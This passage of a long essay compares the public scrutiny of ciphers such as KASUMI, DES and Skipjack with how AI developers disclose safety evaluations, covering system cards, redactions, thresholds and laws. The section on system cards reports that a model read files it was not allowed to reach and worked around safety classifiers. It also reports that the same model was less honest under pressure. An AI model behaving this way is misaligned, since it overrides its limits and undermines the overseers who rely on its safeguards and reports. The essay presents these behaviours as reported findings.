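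Other experts agreed that there was no emergency. In Computerworld's *Researchers use PC to crack encryption for next-gen GSM networks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said somebody should fix the cipher, "but there's no panic here". Karsten Nohl, who had recently helped make the older A5/1 cipher easy to break, told The Register (2010) that an attacker would need several million known pieces of a conversation, and that a call supplies about one a second. His account understates the difficulty, because collecting 67 million blocks at that rate would take more than two years, and the attacker must also choose the blocks.

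SAGE's claim that related-key attacks would not threaten 3G calls has held up, but such attacks have worked against the cipher itself, which SAGE had expected to resist them.

### Was MISTY1 the stronger cipher?

KASUMI is often described as a good cipher that a committee spoiled, which is fair as far as related-key attacks are concerned, though even there MISTY1's advantage depends heavily on its FL functions. In *Practical-Time Attacks Against Reduced Variants of MISTY1*, Dunkelman and Keller (2013) removed these functions and broke all eight rounds with a related-key attack that used only 2^18 messages and about as many steps. Their attacks did not break the complete MISTY1.

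For attacks that use a single key, the order has reversed, and MISTY1 is now the weaker cipher. In 2015 Yosuke Todo published the first attack on the full MISTY1, and in 2016 Achiya Bar-On and Nathan Keller reduced the work to about 2^70 steps. Both attacks need nearly all of the 2^64 possible blocks encrypted under one key, so they are no danger in practice, but they break MISTY1 by the same standard that counts against KASUMI in the related-key setting.

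The corresponding result for KASUMI is far weaker. In *Green Cryptanalysis*, Jia, Rechberger and Wang (2011) recover a 128-bit key from the full cipher four to six times faster than exhaustive search, but this still takes more than 2^125 steps. Some of their attacks need as few as two messages, but even the fastest would take around 10^18 years on a machine testing a trillion keys a second.

One of SAGE's changes may partly explain this. In the 1990s, Japanese researchers attacked five rounds of MISTY1 without its FL functions, using 1,408 chosen messages and a mathematical property of the lookup table S7. 3GPP records that SAGE did not believe the property survived in KASUMI, because SAGE had changed the FI function. Todo's attack on MISTY1 builds on the same general line of work.

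When SAGE adapted MISTY1 into KASUMI, it simplified the key schedule, which made the cipher much weaker against related-key attacks. But KASUMI is the stronger of the two against published single-key attacks, and the single-key setting is the one that matters for telephone calls. Part of the difference may reflect where analysts have spent their time.

### Reuse in GSM with a shorter key

KASUMI already had a second use before any of these attacks on the full cipher appeared. The GSM Association's security group confirmed in May 2001 that the new GSM cipher would use KASUMI (*Development of new A5/3*, 2001). 3GPP's security working group endorsed the plan and asked for a companion, GEA3, for GSM's packet data service (*Reply to LS on the Development of new A5/3*, 2001). SAGE completed both in May 2002.

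One of the 1999 reviewers had advised against using f8 outside 3GPP's system. A5/3 and GEA3 use KASUMI in almost the same way as f8. In 3GPP's *Specification of the A5/3 Encryption Algorithms for GSM and ECSD* (2002), SAGE explains that the GSM Association required a design based on KASUMI and that there was no money to start from scratch. SAGE's stated strategies included avoiding or minimising further outside evaluation, and it judged the new design so similar to f8 that a formal external review was not worth the time and money. Its summary of the 1999 reviews does not mention the reviewer's advice.

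SAGE also copied the 1999 reasoning into the 2002 report, including the sentence about expecting related-key attacks to fail. Blunden and Escott had presented a related-key attack on six rounds the year before, and SAGE could easily have updated the assessment, but the report describes such attacks on only four and five rounds.

Publication went much more smoothly than in 2000. 3GPP's *SAGE deliverables A5/3* (2002) records that the task force leader, when delivering the documents, wrote that everyone had agreed to publish all of them. But nobody commissioned a new review for A5/3, whereas KASUMI had received an outside review despite reaching the public late.

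The biggest change was to the key. GSM used 64-bit keys and KASUMI takes 128 bits, so A5/3 writes the short key twice. *On related-key attacks and KASUMI* (Nguyen, Robshaw and Wang, 2011) points out that, as a side effect, any change to the short key appears in two places. It proves that no three-round differential can then succeed with probability above 2^-18, compared with the one in four that the sandwich attack relies on. The attack would need more than 2^72 pairs of messages, but only 2^64 different blocks exist. So although the 2010 paper presenting the attack had "the A5/3 Cryptosystem" in its title, the attack did not work on A5/3 with the key length that GSM used.

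The short key is itself a much more serious weakness. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would try all 2^64 in about seven months. Jia and colleagues found methods that make the search two to three times faster, and suggested that these could save an attacker money and energy. 3GPP later specified A5/4, a version with a 128-bit key. Its *Specification of the A5/4 Encryption Algorithms for GSM and ECSD* describes A5/4 as otherwise the same algorithm. The longer key rules out exhaustive search but removes the accidental protection that the short key gave against the sandwich attack.

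GSM also had a weakness that no improvement to KASUMI could fix. A paper sent to 3GPP's security working group in 2005 describes how an attacker could record a call protected by a strong cipher, then use a false base station to make the phone encrypt data with the same key and a weak cipher. Breaking the weak cipher reveals the key, which the attacker can use to decrypt the recorded call. This would have been far easier for an eavesdropper than a related-key attack.

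### Follow-up reviews and a second cipher

SAGE had accepted a reviewer's advice to update the evaluation at least every five years. It is unclear whether 3GPP ever held such reviews. The A5/3 report of 2002 came closest, but it mostly reused the old analysis. Academic researchers happened to publish major results in 2005 and 2010, roughly matching the recommended timetable, but they chose their own topics and nobody was obliged to examine the cipher.

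SAGE sometimes used newer findings. In July 2002, somebody proposed using f9, the tamper check, for a different purpose and with a longer output. ETSI SAGE advised against this in *Use of Kasumi-based functions for Group release security solution* (2002), partly because of the forgery attack that Knudsen and Mitchell had reported in 2000.

3GPP also gave 3G a second pair of algorithms, UEA2 for encryption and UIA2 for detecting tampering, which use a different type of cipher called SNOW 3G. Handsets must support both this pair and the KASUMI pair. It is not clear whether the related-key attack of 2005 influenced this decision, but a backup is useful even without a known attack. An attack on one cipher is unlikely to work on a very different one, so if reviewers have missed a flaw in KASUMI, operators already have a replacement installed in their customers' phones.

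Writing up the evaluation also became normal practice. The documents accompanying 3GPP's *Specification of the MILENAGE algorithm set*, which covers the login functions, include design and evaluation reports for UEA2 and UIA2 and for two later algorithm families.

### How long discovery took

| Year | Analysts | Rounds broken | Setting | Messages | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | SAGE's task force | 5 | Related keys | About 390,000 pairs | 2^36 |
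| 2001 | Blunden and Escott | 6 | Related keys | About 390,000 pairs | 2^112 |
| 2005 | Biham and colleagues | 8 | Four related keys | 2^54.6 | 2^76.1 |
| 2010 | Dunkelman and colleagues | 8 | Four related keys | 2^26 | 2^32 |
| 2011 | Jia and colleagues | 8 | Single key | 2 to 2^32 | 4 to 6 times less than exhaustive search |

The practical attack came nine years and four months after the specification was published in September 2000. The commissioned reviewers had worked for four weeks, but even a full year would probably not have been enough, because the decisive technique did not exist until 2004. The weakness was exposed because the cipher stayed available while other people, often working on other ciphers, developed better methods.

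Publication also let researchers correct one another. Dunkelman and colleagues showed that SAGE had been wrong about related keys, and Nguyen and colleagues then showed that the new attack did not apply to A5/3 with a 64-bit key. Neither group needed permission from 3GPP or the GSM Association. Product designers also learned not to use KASUMI where an attacker might be able to manipulate the keys.

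Publishing the cipher did not make it easy to replace. By January 2010, according to Computerworld, about 1.2 billion handsets could already use A5/3, though only a few of the world's 800 or so operators had switched it on. Operators still had good reason to do so, because eavesdroppers could break the older cipher with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment. But if the attack had been practical against calls, the industry would have learned of it when the flawed design was already in more than a billion phones.

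## What AI developers disclose and withhold about their evaluations

After September 2000, anyone who doubted SAGE's verdict on KASUMI could download the cipher and attack it, but people who doubt an AI developer's safety claims rely mostly on documents, especially the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons to the model's welfare. OpenAI and Google publish similar documents about their models.

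Anthropic's card contains many results and a fair amount about methods, but much less about what separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. Most outsiders cannot use the version of the model that its most serious claims are about.

### What a system card contains

Anthropic offers the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic notes throughout the card which form was tested. It ran most of the tests itself.

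Developers often describe their methods in enough detail for a reader to criticise them. In one biology test, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that the model has no information about. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts, with a limit of two hours and a million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the work with the same rubric it had used for 57 human participants.

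Outsiders cannot check whether a larger allowance would have produced better scores, because the sequences are unpublished. Withholding them keeps them out of models' training data.

The card's executive summary also includes results unfavourable to Anthropic. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. By contrast, SAGE's one-page letter of December 1999 left out the reviewers' most awkward remarks.

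The card omits most of the raw material. It gives ratings and medians from the sessions in which experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help, but not the plans or the conversations. Anthropic has to judge whether AI could replace its research staff, so it also collected cases in which the model did worse than a skilled human researcher. It describes these cases "at a high level" and quotes none of them.

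### Redactions and unreleased models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so a model that it uses only internally does not get one. Such a model can still do harm, for instance when staff rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems. Anthropic covers these models in its regular risk reports, which assess all its models together. The August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses an internal model under the name "Model 2". Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

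The public versions of these reports omit some material. Anthropic cut an entire appendix from its February 2026 report, and the contents list gives its title only as "Appendix redacted". In a pilot report the year before, Anthropic explained that it removes text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, as well as text that would reveal business secrets with too little benefit to the public to justify it.

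A company has a clear reason not to publish advice that helps an attacker. Commercial sensitivity is harder to accept on trust as a reason for redaction, because the company is weighing its own interests against the public's. Anthropic did show the full text of the pilot report to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the February 2026 report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every conclusion that depends on evidence the public cannot see. For KASUMI, the public had only SAGE's summaries of the outside reviews, without such markings.

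The August report also shows how much outsiders can miss. Anthropic has used classifiers since May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that until April 2026, these classifiers were not running on the company's 133 million chats with contractors. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. But it names such classifiers among the protections that keep the risk from its models low, and for eleven months readers of its public documents were unlikely to discover the gap.

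Developers sometimes publish a number without the information needed to interpret it. After a series of security incidents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and reported three incidents. A follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar lists questions that the company had not fully answered. Casar asked which models, dates and types of evaluation the runs covered, whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents, what instructions the models had received, and what their written reasoning showed. Readers need to know what was in the sample to judge whether three incidents is a low rate.

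### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. This claim is important and fairly well documented, so it is a good one to examine in detail.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon. Anthropic already treats its recent top models as having reached CB-1 and applies extra protections to them. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Under the definition in Anthropic's September card, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" and complete the whole process, from design to deployment.

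Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic uses a harmless substitute. For Mythos 5.1, it and Frontier Design Group set up five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. If the generalists did as well as the specialists, this would suggest that the model could supply the missing expertise.

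The specialist teams scored only slightly higher than the generalist teams, and the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario, though specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

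The November exercise was larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the new system card. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited only loosely relevant research and exaggerated how original its ideas were.

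The model saves experts a great deal of time, and the amount has grown quickly. But it also makes mistakes that only an expert would catch, which is a sensible reason to doubt that it can replace one. Anthropic decided that the mistakes matter more. Mowshowitz agrees, but he asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this kind of testing will reveal in advance when a model has made a sudden jump.

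The exact threshold is difficult to determine because Anthropic defines it in words. The closest thing to a number in the September card is a scale on which experts rate how much the model helps, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). No expert has yet given a model a 4, but Anthropic does not say how many 4s it would take to change the verdict.

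Very few people gave these ratings. Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. KASUMI's outside reviewers disagreed in much the same way over related-key attacks. When a handful of experts disagree this much, the verdict may depend on who was asked.

The tests may also have understated what the models can do. The experts in September mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. Anthropic suspected that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the final one, and wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence. In November, teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools. The teams had to work around these problems because they had only 16 hours, whereas a malicious group with months to spare could fix them.

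The claim about Mythos 5.2 can be divided along the same lines as a cipher review:

| Part of the assessment | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How Fable 5.2 behaves with its safeguards on | What the same model can do in biology with them off |
| The method | The type of exercise, the time limit and the number of participants | The full instructions, the conversations, and whether the teams got the best out of the model |
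| The results | Feasibility scores, estimates of time saved, participants' opinions | The plans behind those figures |
| The reasons | The definition of the threshold and the model's main weaknesses | How Anthropic weighed the evidence, and what would have changed its mind |
| The assessors | What kinds of expert took part | Who they were and on what terms they worked |

The first row shows the biggest difference from KASUMI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, and that Fable's strong biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. A sceptic can therefore use the model for almost anything except the tasks this claim is about. Organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos, but Anthropic decides who gets access. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company limits access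 because the model could be used for both good and harm.

That is a reasonable explanation for restricting the model. It would also justify keeping the experts' conversations private, since a transcript of a specialist trying to design a weapon could be dangerous even if the attempt failed. But it doesn't explain why the cut-off is missing, because publishing the result that would have changed Anthropic's decision would not help anyone build a weapon. The company may not have settled on a cut-off, which would be understandable with evidence this varied, but readers should know if so.

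Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than its weaker models, even though it had decided that neither had crossed the CB-2 threshold. If that decision was wrong, some of the extra protection was already in place, so the mistake would do less harm.

### When models outgrow the tests

Anthropic sets numerical benchmarks for its automated biology tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed most of them. On two long tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus, it scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a benchmark of 0.80. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It also beat three-quarters of the human participants in the RNA test. Anthropic regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a verdict, and it gave more weight to the human exercises.

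The same card describes a similar case, a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with higher risk. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. It also stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

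Each of these decisions is defensible, because a test can no longer distinguish between new models once they all get nearly full marks, and influencing simulated people is not the same as influencing real ones. But together, the decisions replace comparable scores with judgements that outsiders cannot compare. Cryptanalysts did not have this problem with KASUMI, because an attack on six rounds means the same thing no matter who reports it.

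When a developer publishes a numerical threshold, critics can use it to dispute the developer's conclusions. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research refers to "dramatic acceleration" of progress, and the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not produced one. In his review of the 5.2 card, Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks the company should have treated the threshold as crossed.

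Outsiders could have this argument because they knew roughly where Anthropic's threshold for AI research was. But they could not settle it, because Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures of acceleration from the public risk report as too sensitive. For biology, by contrast, the company published a good deal of data but left the threshold vague.

### How much developers commit to in advance

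An evaluation result is easier to trust if the developer has said beforehand what it will measure and how it will respond. Twelve AI companies have published such plans, usually under a name like "safety framework". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so companies and other readers can check them.

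Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practices found among the twelve companies, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use. Anthropic's disclosures are probably closer to the best in the industry than to the average.

| Area | Best practice across all twelve | Median company |
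|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The highest score achieved was lowest in analysis and evaluation, the area that covers how companies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tended to write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so an outsider could not show that a company had broken its commitment if it didn't take them.

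The companies' internal oversight was weak on paper too. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. In other dangerous industries, people in these roles are supposed to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

Stelling and colleagues based these percentages on what companies had written, so a company with good practices but a thin document would score badly, while one that ignored its impressive document would score well. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. They also acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Companies have had a year to revise their frameworks since the study appeared in late 2025.

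The study found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Without a record of changes, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does list the changes to its policy since the previous report, including one to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing Anthropic's verdicts on different models therefore has to check which version of the threshold applied. KASUMI was judged against the work needed for exhaustive key search, a standard nobody could change after the results came in.

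Researchers at Stanford University take a broader approach in their Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies item by item on what they disclose about their models. These scores depend heavily on how much detail earns a point. In the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company a point for disclosing how it acquires training data. The supporting passage lists broad types of source, such as public web pages, third parties and paid contractors, which is useful but not enough to reconstruct the data. A company can score highly for transparency even when outsiders can check very little of what it has done.

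### What the law makes public

Until recently, companies could decide how much to publish about their evaluations. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by academics commissioned by California's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. It named testing before release as one of the subjects on which the public lacked information. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with public disclosure, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation.

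California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopts part of this advice. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because the law requires only summaries of these assessments, developers can comply without releasing test questions, transcripts or the full reasoning behind a decision.

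The law also lets a developer redact text to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The grounds for redaction are broader than the two Anthropic gave in its pilot report, but the required explanation is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing and roughly what it was.

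The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the state can keep these summaries confidential. The public might never have heard of Model 2 without Anthropic's own risk report.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Developers therefore have an incentive to promise to act "as appropriate" rather than when a score reaches a certain level, because breaking a specific promise is easier to detect. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.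 That should discourage lies, but it does little to prevent honest overconfidence, which was the problem with SAGE's expectation that related-key attacks would fail.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in outline to California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under both laws, the public learns more about what companies plan to do than about how they reached a particular verdict.

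The European Union relies more on its regulator. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, including its evaluation results and the case for releasing it. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials may therefore see reasons for a decision that the public cannot examine.

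None of this gives an ordinary researcher the kind of access that cryptanalysts had to KASUMI. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for outsiders who test a company's models in good faith. California's legislators protected whistleblowers in SB 53 but left out the safe harbor. An employee who knows that a system card is misleading can now report it with some legal protection, but an outsider still needs the developer's permission to check the card by testing the model.

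## The case for trusting closed assessment by experts

Some people who test AI models for governments think outsiders should not be able to check everything. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, decides which models are capable enough for the programme to cover. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

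Supporters of closed assessment accept that the public cannot verify the result. They argue that the public is still safer, because the best-informed people do the testing and publishing the details would help attackers or spoil the tests. Two well-documented cases from cryptography support them. In both, experts withheld important information for years, and their judgement held up when the information came out.

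### Why evaluators withhold details

To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators have to write down the difficult steps and the correct answers. A full set of questions and answers could therefore serve as a partial manual. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

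An experiment in 2021 showed how easily a safety test can be used to cause harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had software that predicted which possible drugs would be toxic, so that chemists could avoid them. Its researchers reversed the scoring to favour toxicity, and within six hours the software had proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They published an account of the experiment but withheld most of the molecules. No attacker was involved, so this is only indirect evidence that a published AI test would help one. Still, evaluators have good reason to be careful when one mistake could do so much harm.

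Publishing a test can also ruin it through contamination, which happens when its questions get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce answers it could not have produced otherwise. In 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, although the best models showed little difference.

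Contamination can distort results in either direction, depending on the test. A model that has memorised answers about viruses will look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, but one that has learned to refuse the exact requests in a safeguard test will look safer than it is. In either case, contamination is a reason to hide questions that are still in use, but not scores or retired questions.

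Evaluators also worry about deliberate cheating. Britain's institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, kept its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". In the best-known example of such manipulation, Volkswagen knew how regulators tested diesel engines in the laboratory and wrote software that detected the test and reduced emissions during it. In 2015 US authorities announced that its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

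This justifies an independent evaluator hiding its tests from developers. It is a much weaker justification for a developer hiding its own tests from the public, because the developer is the party with a reason to cheat. Outside researchers could also test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission, an advantage that AI researchers often lack. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads.

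Some assessments require information that most outsiders are not allowed to see. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to test its models for nuclear risks, because much of what an assessor needs to know about nuclear weapons is classified. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

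Giving more people access to AI models also creates security risks. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The researchers found no common system for granting or revoking outside evaluators' access to models, or for managing their login credentials. Each additional account is another one a spy could steal, so a small group of vetted experts is easier to protect than a large public programme.

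### Where the reasons for secrecy run out

These arguments apply to particular questions, answers and techniques, but governments sometimes withhold much more. The White House finished the rules for its voluntary testing programme in August 2026 and did not publish them, although only the benchmark and the threshold had to be classified. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

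Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that secrecy about the benchmark may be partly unavoidable. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing when testing starts or how a company can take part. The secrecy may even reduce testing. According to Semafor, people in the industry fear that companies that weren't briefed will stay out because they know too little about the programme.

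In June, administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research where possible. He noted that CAISI had already published security weaknesses it found in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An evaluator can evidently do classified work and still tell the public a good deal.

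Britain's AI Security Institute claims less than a developer that announces its model is safe. The institute writes that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a public analysis of trends in the tests the institute has run since November 2023. Anyone who trusts the institute therefore has to trust its measurements, but does not have to accept a verdict that a given model is safe to release.

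### The secret reasons behind DES

The designers of the American encryption standard DES are the classic example of experts who had a good reason for keeping quiet. DES has 16 rounds and relies on eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. IBM designed the S-boxes around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA. The government published the complete tables when it adopted DES, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen them. Many people suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let anyone who knew of it read encrypted messages.

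About two decades after the design, Coppersmith (1994) explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. Academic researchers worked out the technique only in the late 1980s. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique and lost the United States an advantage over other countries.

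Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes, listed eight criteria for them. One requires that if two inputs differ in a single bit, the outputs differ in at least two, so that small differences spread. Another limits how well an attacker can predict the difference between outputs. For any given difference between inputs, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and at most eight of them may produce the same output difference, so the attacker's prediction for one S-box is right at most a quarter of the time.

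An attacker has to make many such predictions in a row. The most promising pattern involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, so IBM added a criterion specifically to make it unlikely. The best chance that remains of getting past the three boxes is:

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

The best differential attack on DES has to get past the cipher's S-boxes six times, which happens about once in 2^47 attempts. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the technique in public, estimated that they would need about that many chosen messages, or more than a million gigabytes of data. In the preface to their 1993 book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they noted that DES had withstood every attack published up to then.

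IBM's fear about publication was also realistic. In 1990 Sean Murphy described differential cryptanalysis in an attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. If IBM had explained its S-boxes in 1977, attackers could have started looking for other vulnerable ciphers much earlier, but designers could also have started defending against the technique earlier. The secrecy protected an American advantage and disadvantaged people who used other countries' ciphers.

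IBM's private knowledge also had gaps. Mitsuru Matsui, who later designed MISTY1, developed linear cryptanalysis in the early 1990s and used it to attack DES with about a tenth as much data as differential cryptanalysis needed. One of IBM's criteria gave some protection by keeping each output bit from depending too simply on the input. A stronger version, covering combinations of output bits, would have helped more, but Coppersmith did not recall the team using it. Trying all the 56-bit keys was still easier than either attack.

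DES was also only partly closed. IBM withheld the design criteria for the S-boxes, but anyone could study the published tables, and researchers at Stanford worked out several of the criteria in 1976. People who used DES in the 1980s could rely on years of failed public attacks as well as IBM's word. When Coppersmith finally published the criteria, readers could check that the S-boxes met them. DES therefore supports trusting experts who withhold their reasons, as long as outsiders can examine the product.

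### The Skipjack review

In April 1993 the US government announced plans for the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while allowing law enforcement to obtain the keys and listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher the NSA kept secret. To answer suspicions of a trap door, the government promised that respected outside experts would examine the classified details and publish their findings.

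*Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reported that NIST, the government's standards agency, invited 11 experts to review the cipher and that six declined. Reviewers had to get a security clearance and keep the cipher's workings secret. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

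The reviewers were well qualified, but some had ties to the people they were checking. Tuchman had been on IBM's DES team, Maher was working on an AT&T telephone device that would use the chip, and Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. Reviewers with the right experience and no connections would have been hard to find, but these ties gave sceptics a reason to worry.

The panel met on 21–23 June and 19–21 July, and published its report on 28 July. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes how Skipjack's designer gave the panel the complete algorithm and the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA's evaluation team then explained how his staff had tried to break it. Between the meetings, Denning ran statistical tests on a supercomputer at the NSA with help from its staff, and studied whether differential cryptanalysis would work.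 Kent compared Skipjack with the NSA's other ciphers.

The panel acknowledged that it did not have time for a full evaluation, which would have taken "many man-years of effort", so it concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own work. The NSA reported that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The panel could judge whether this account was credible but could not repeat the work in five weeks.

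Brickell and colleagues reached three conclusions:

| Conclusion in 1993 | How it held up |
|---|---|
| No significant risk from exhaustive search for 30 to 40 years | Nobody has publicly searched all 2^80 keys, but the panel's benchmark weakened quickly |
| No significant risk from a shortcut | By 2005, outsiders had a shortcut against 31 rounds but not the full 32 |
| Skipjack's strength does not depend on secrecy | The full cipher survived the first years of public analysis |

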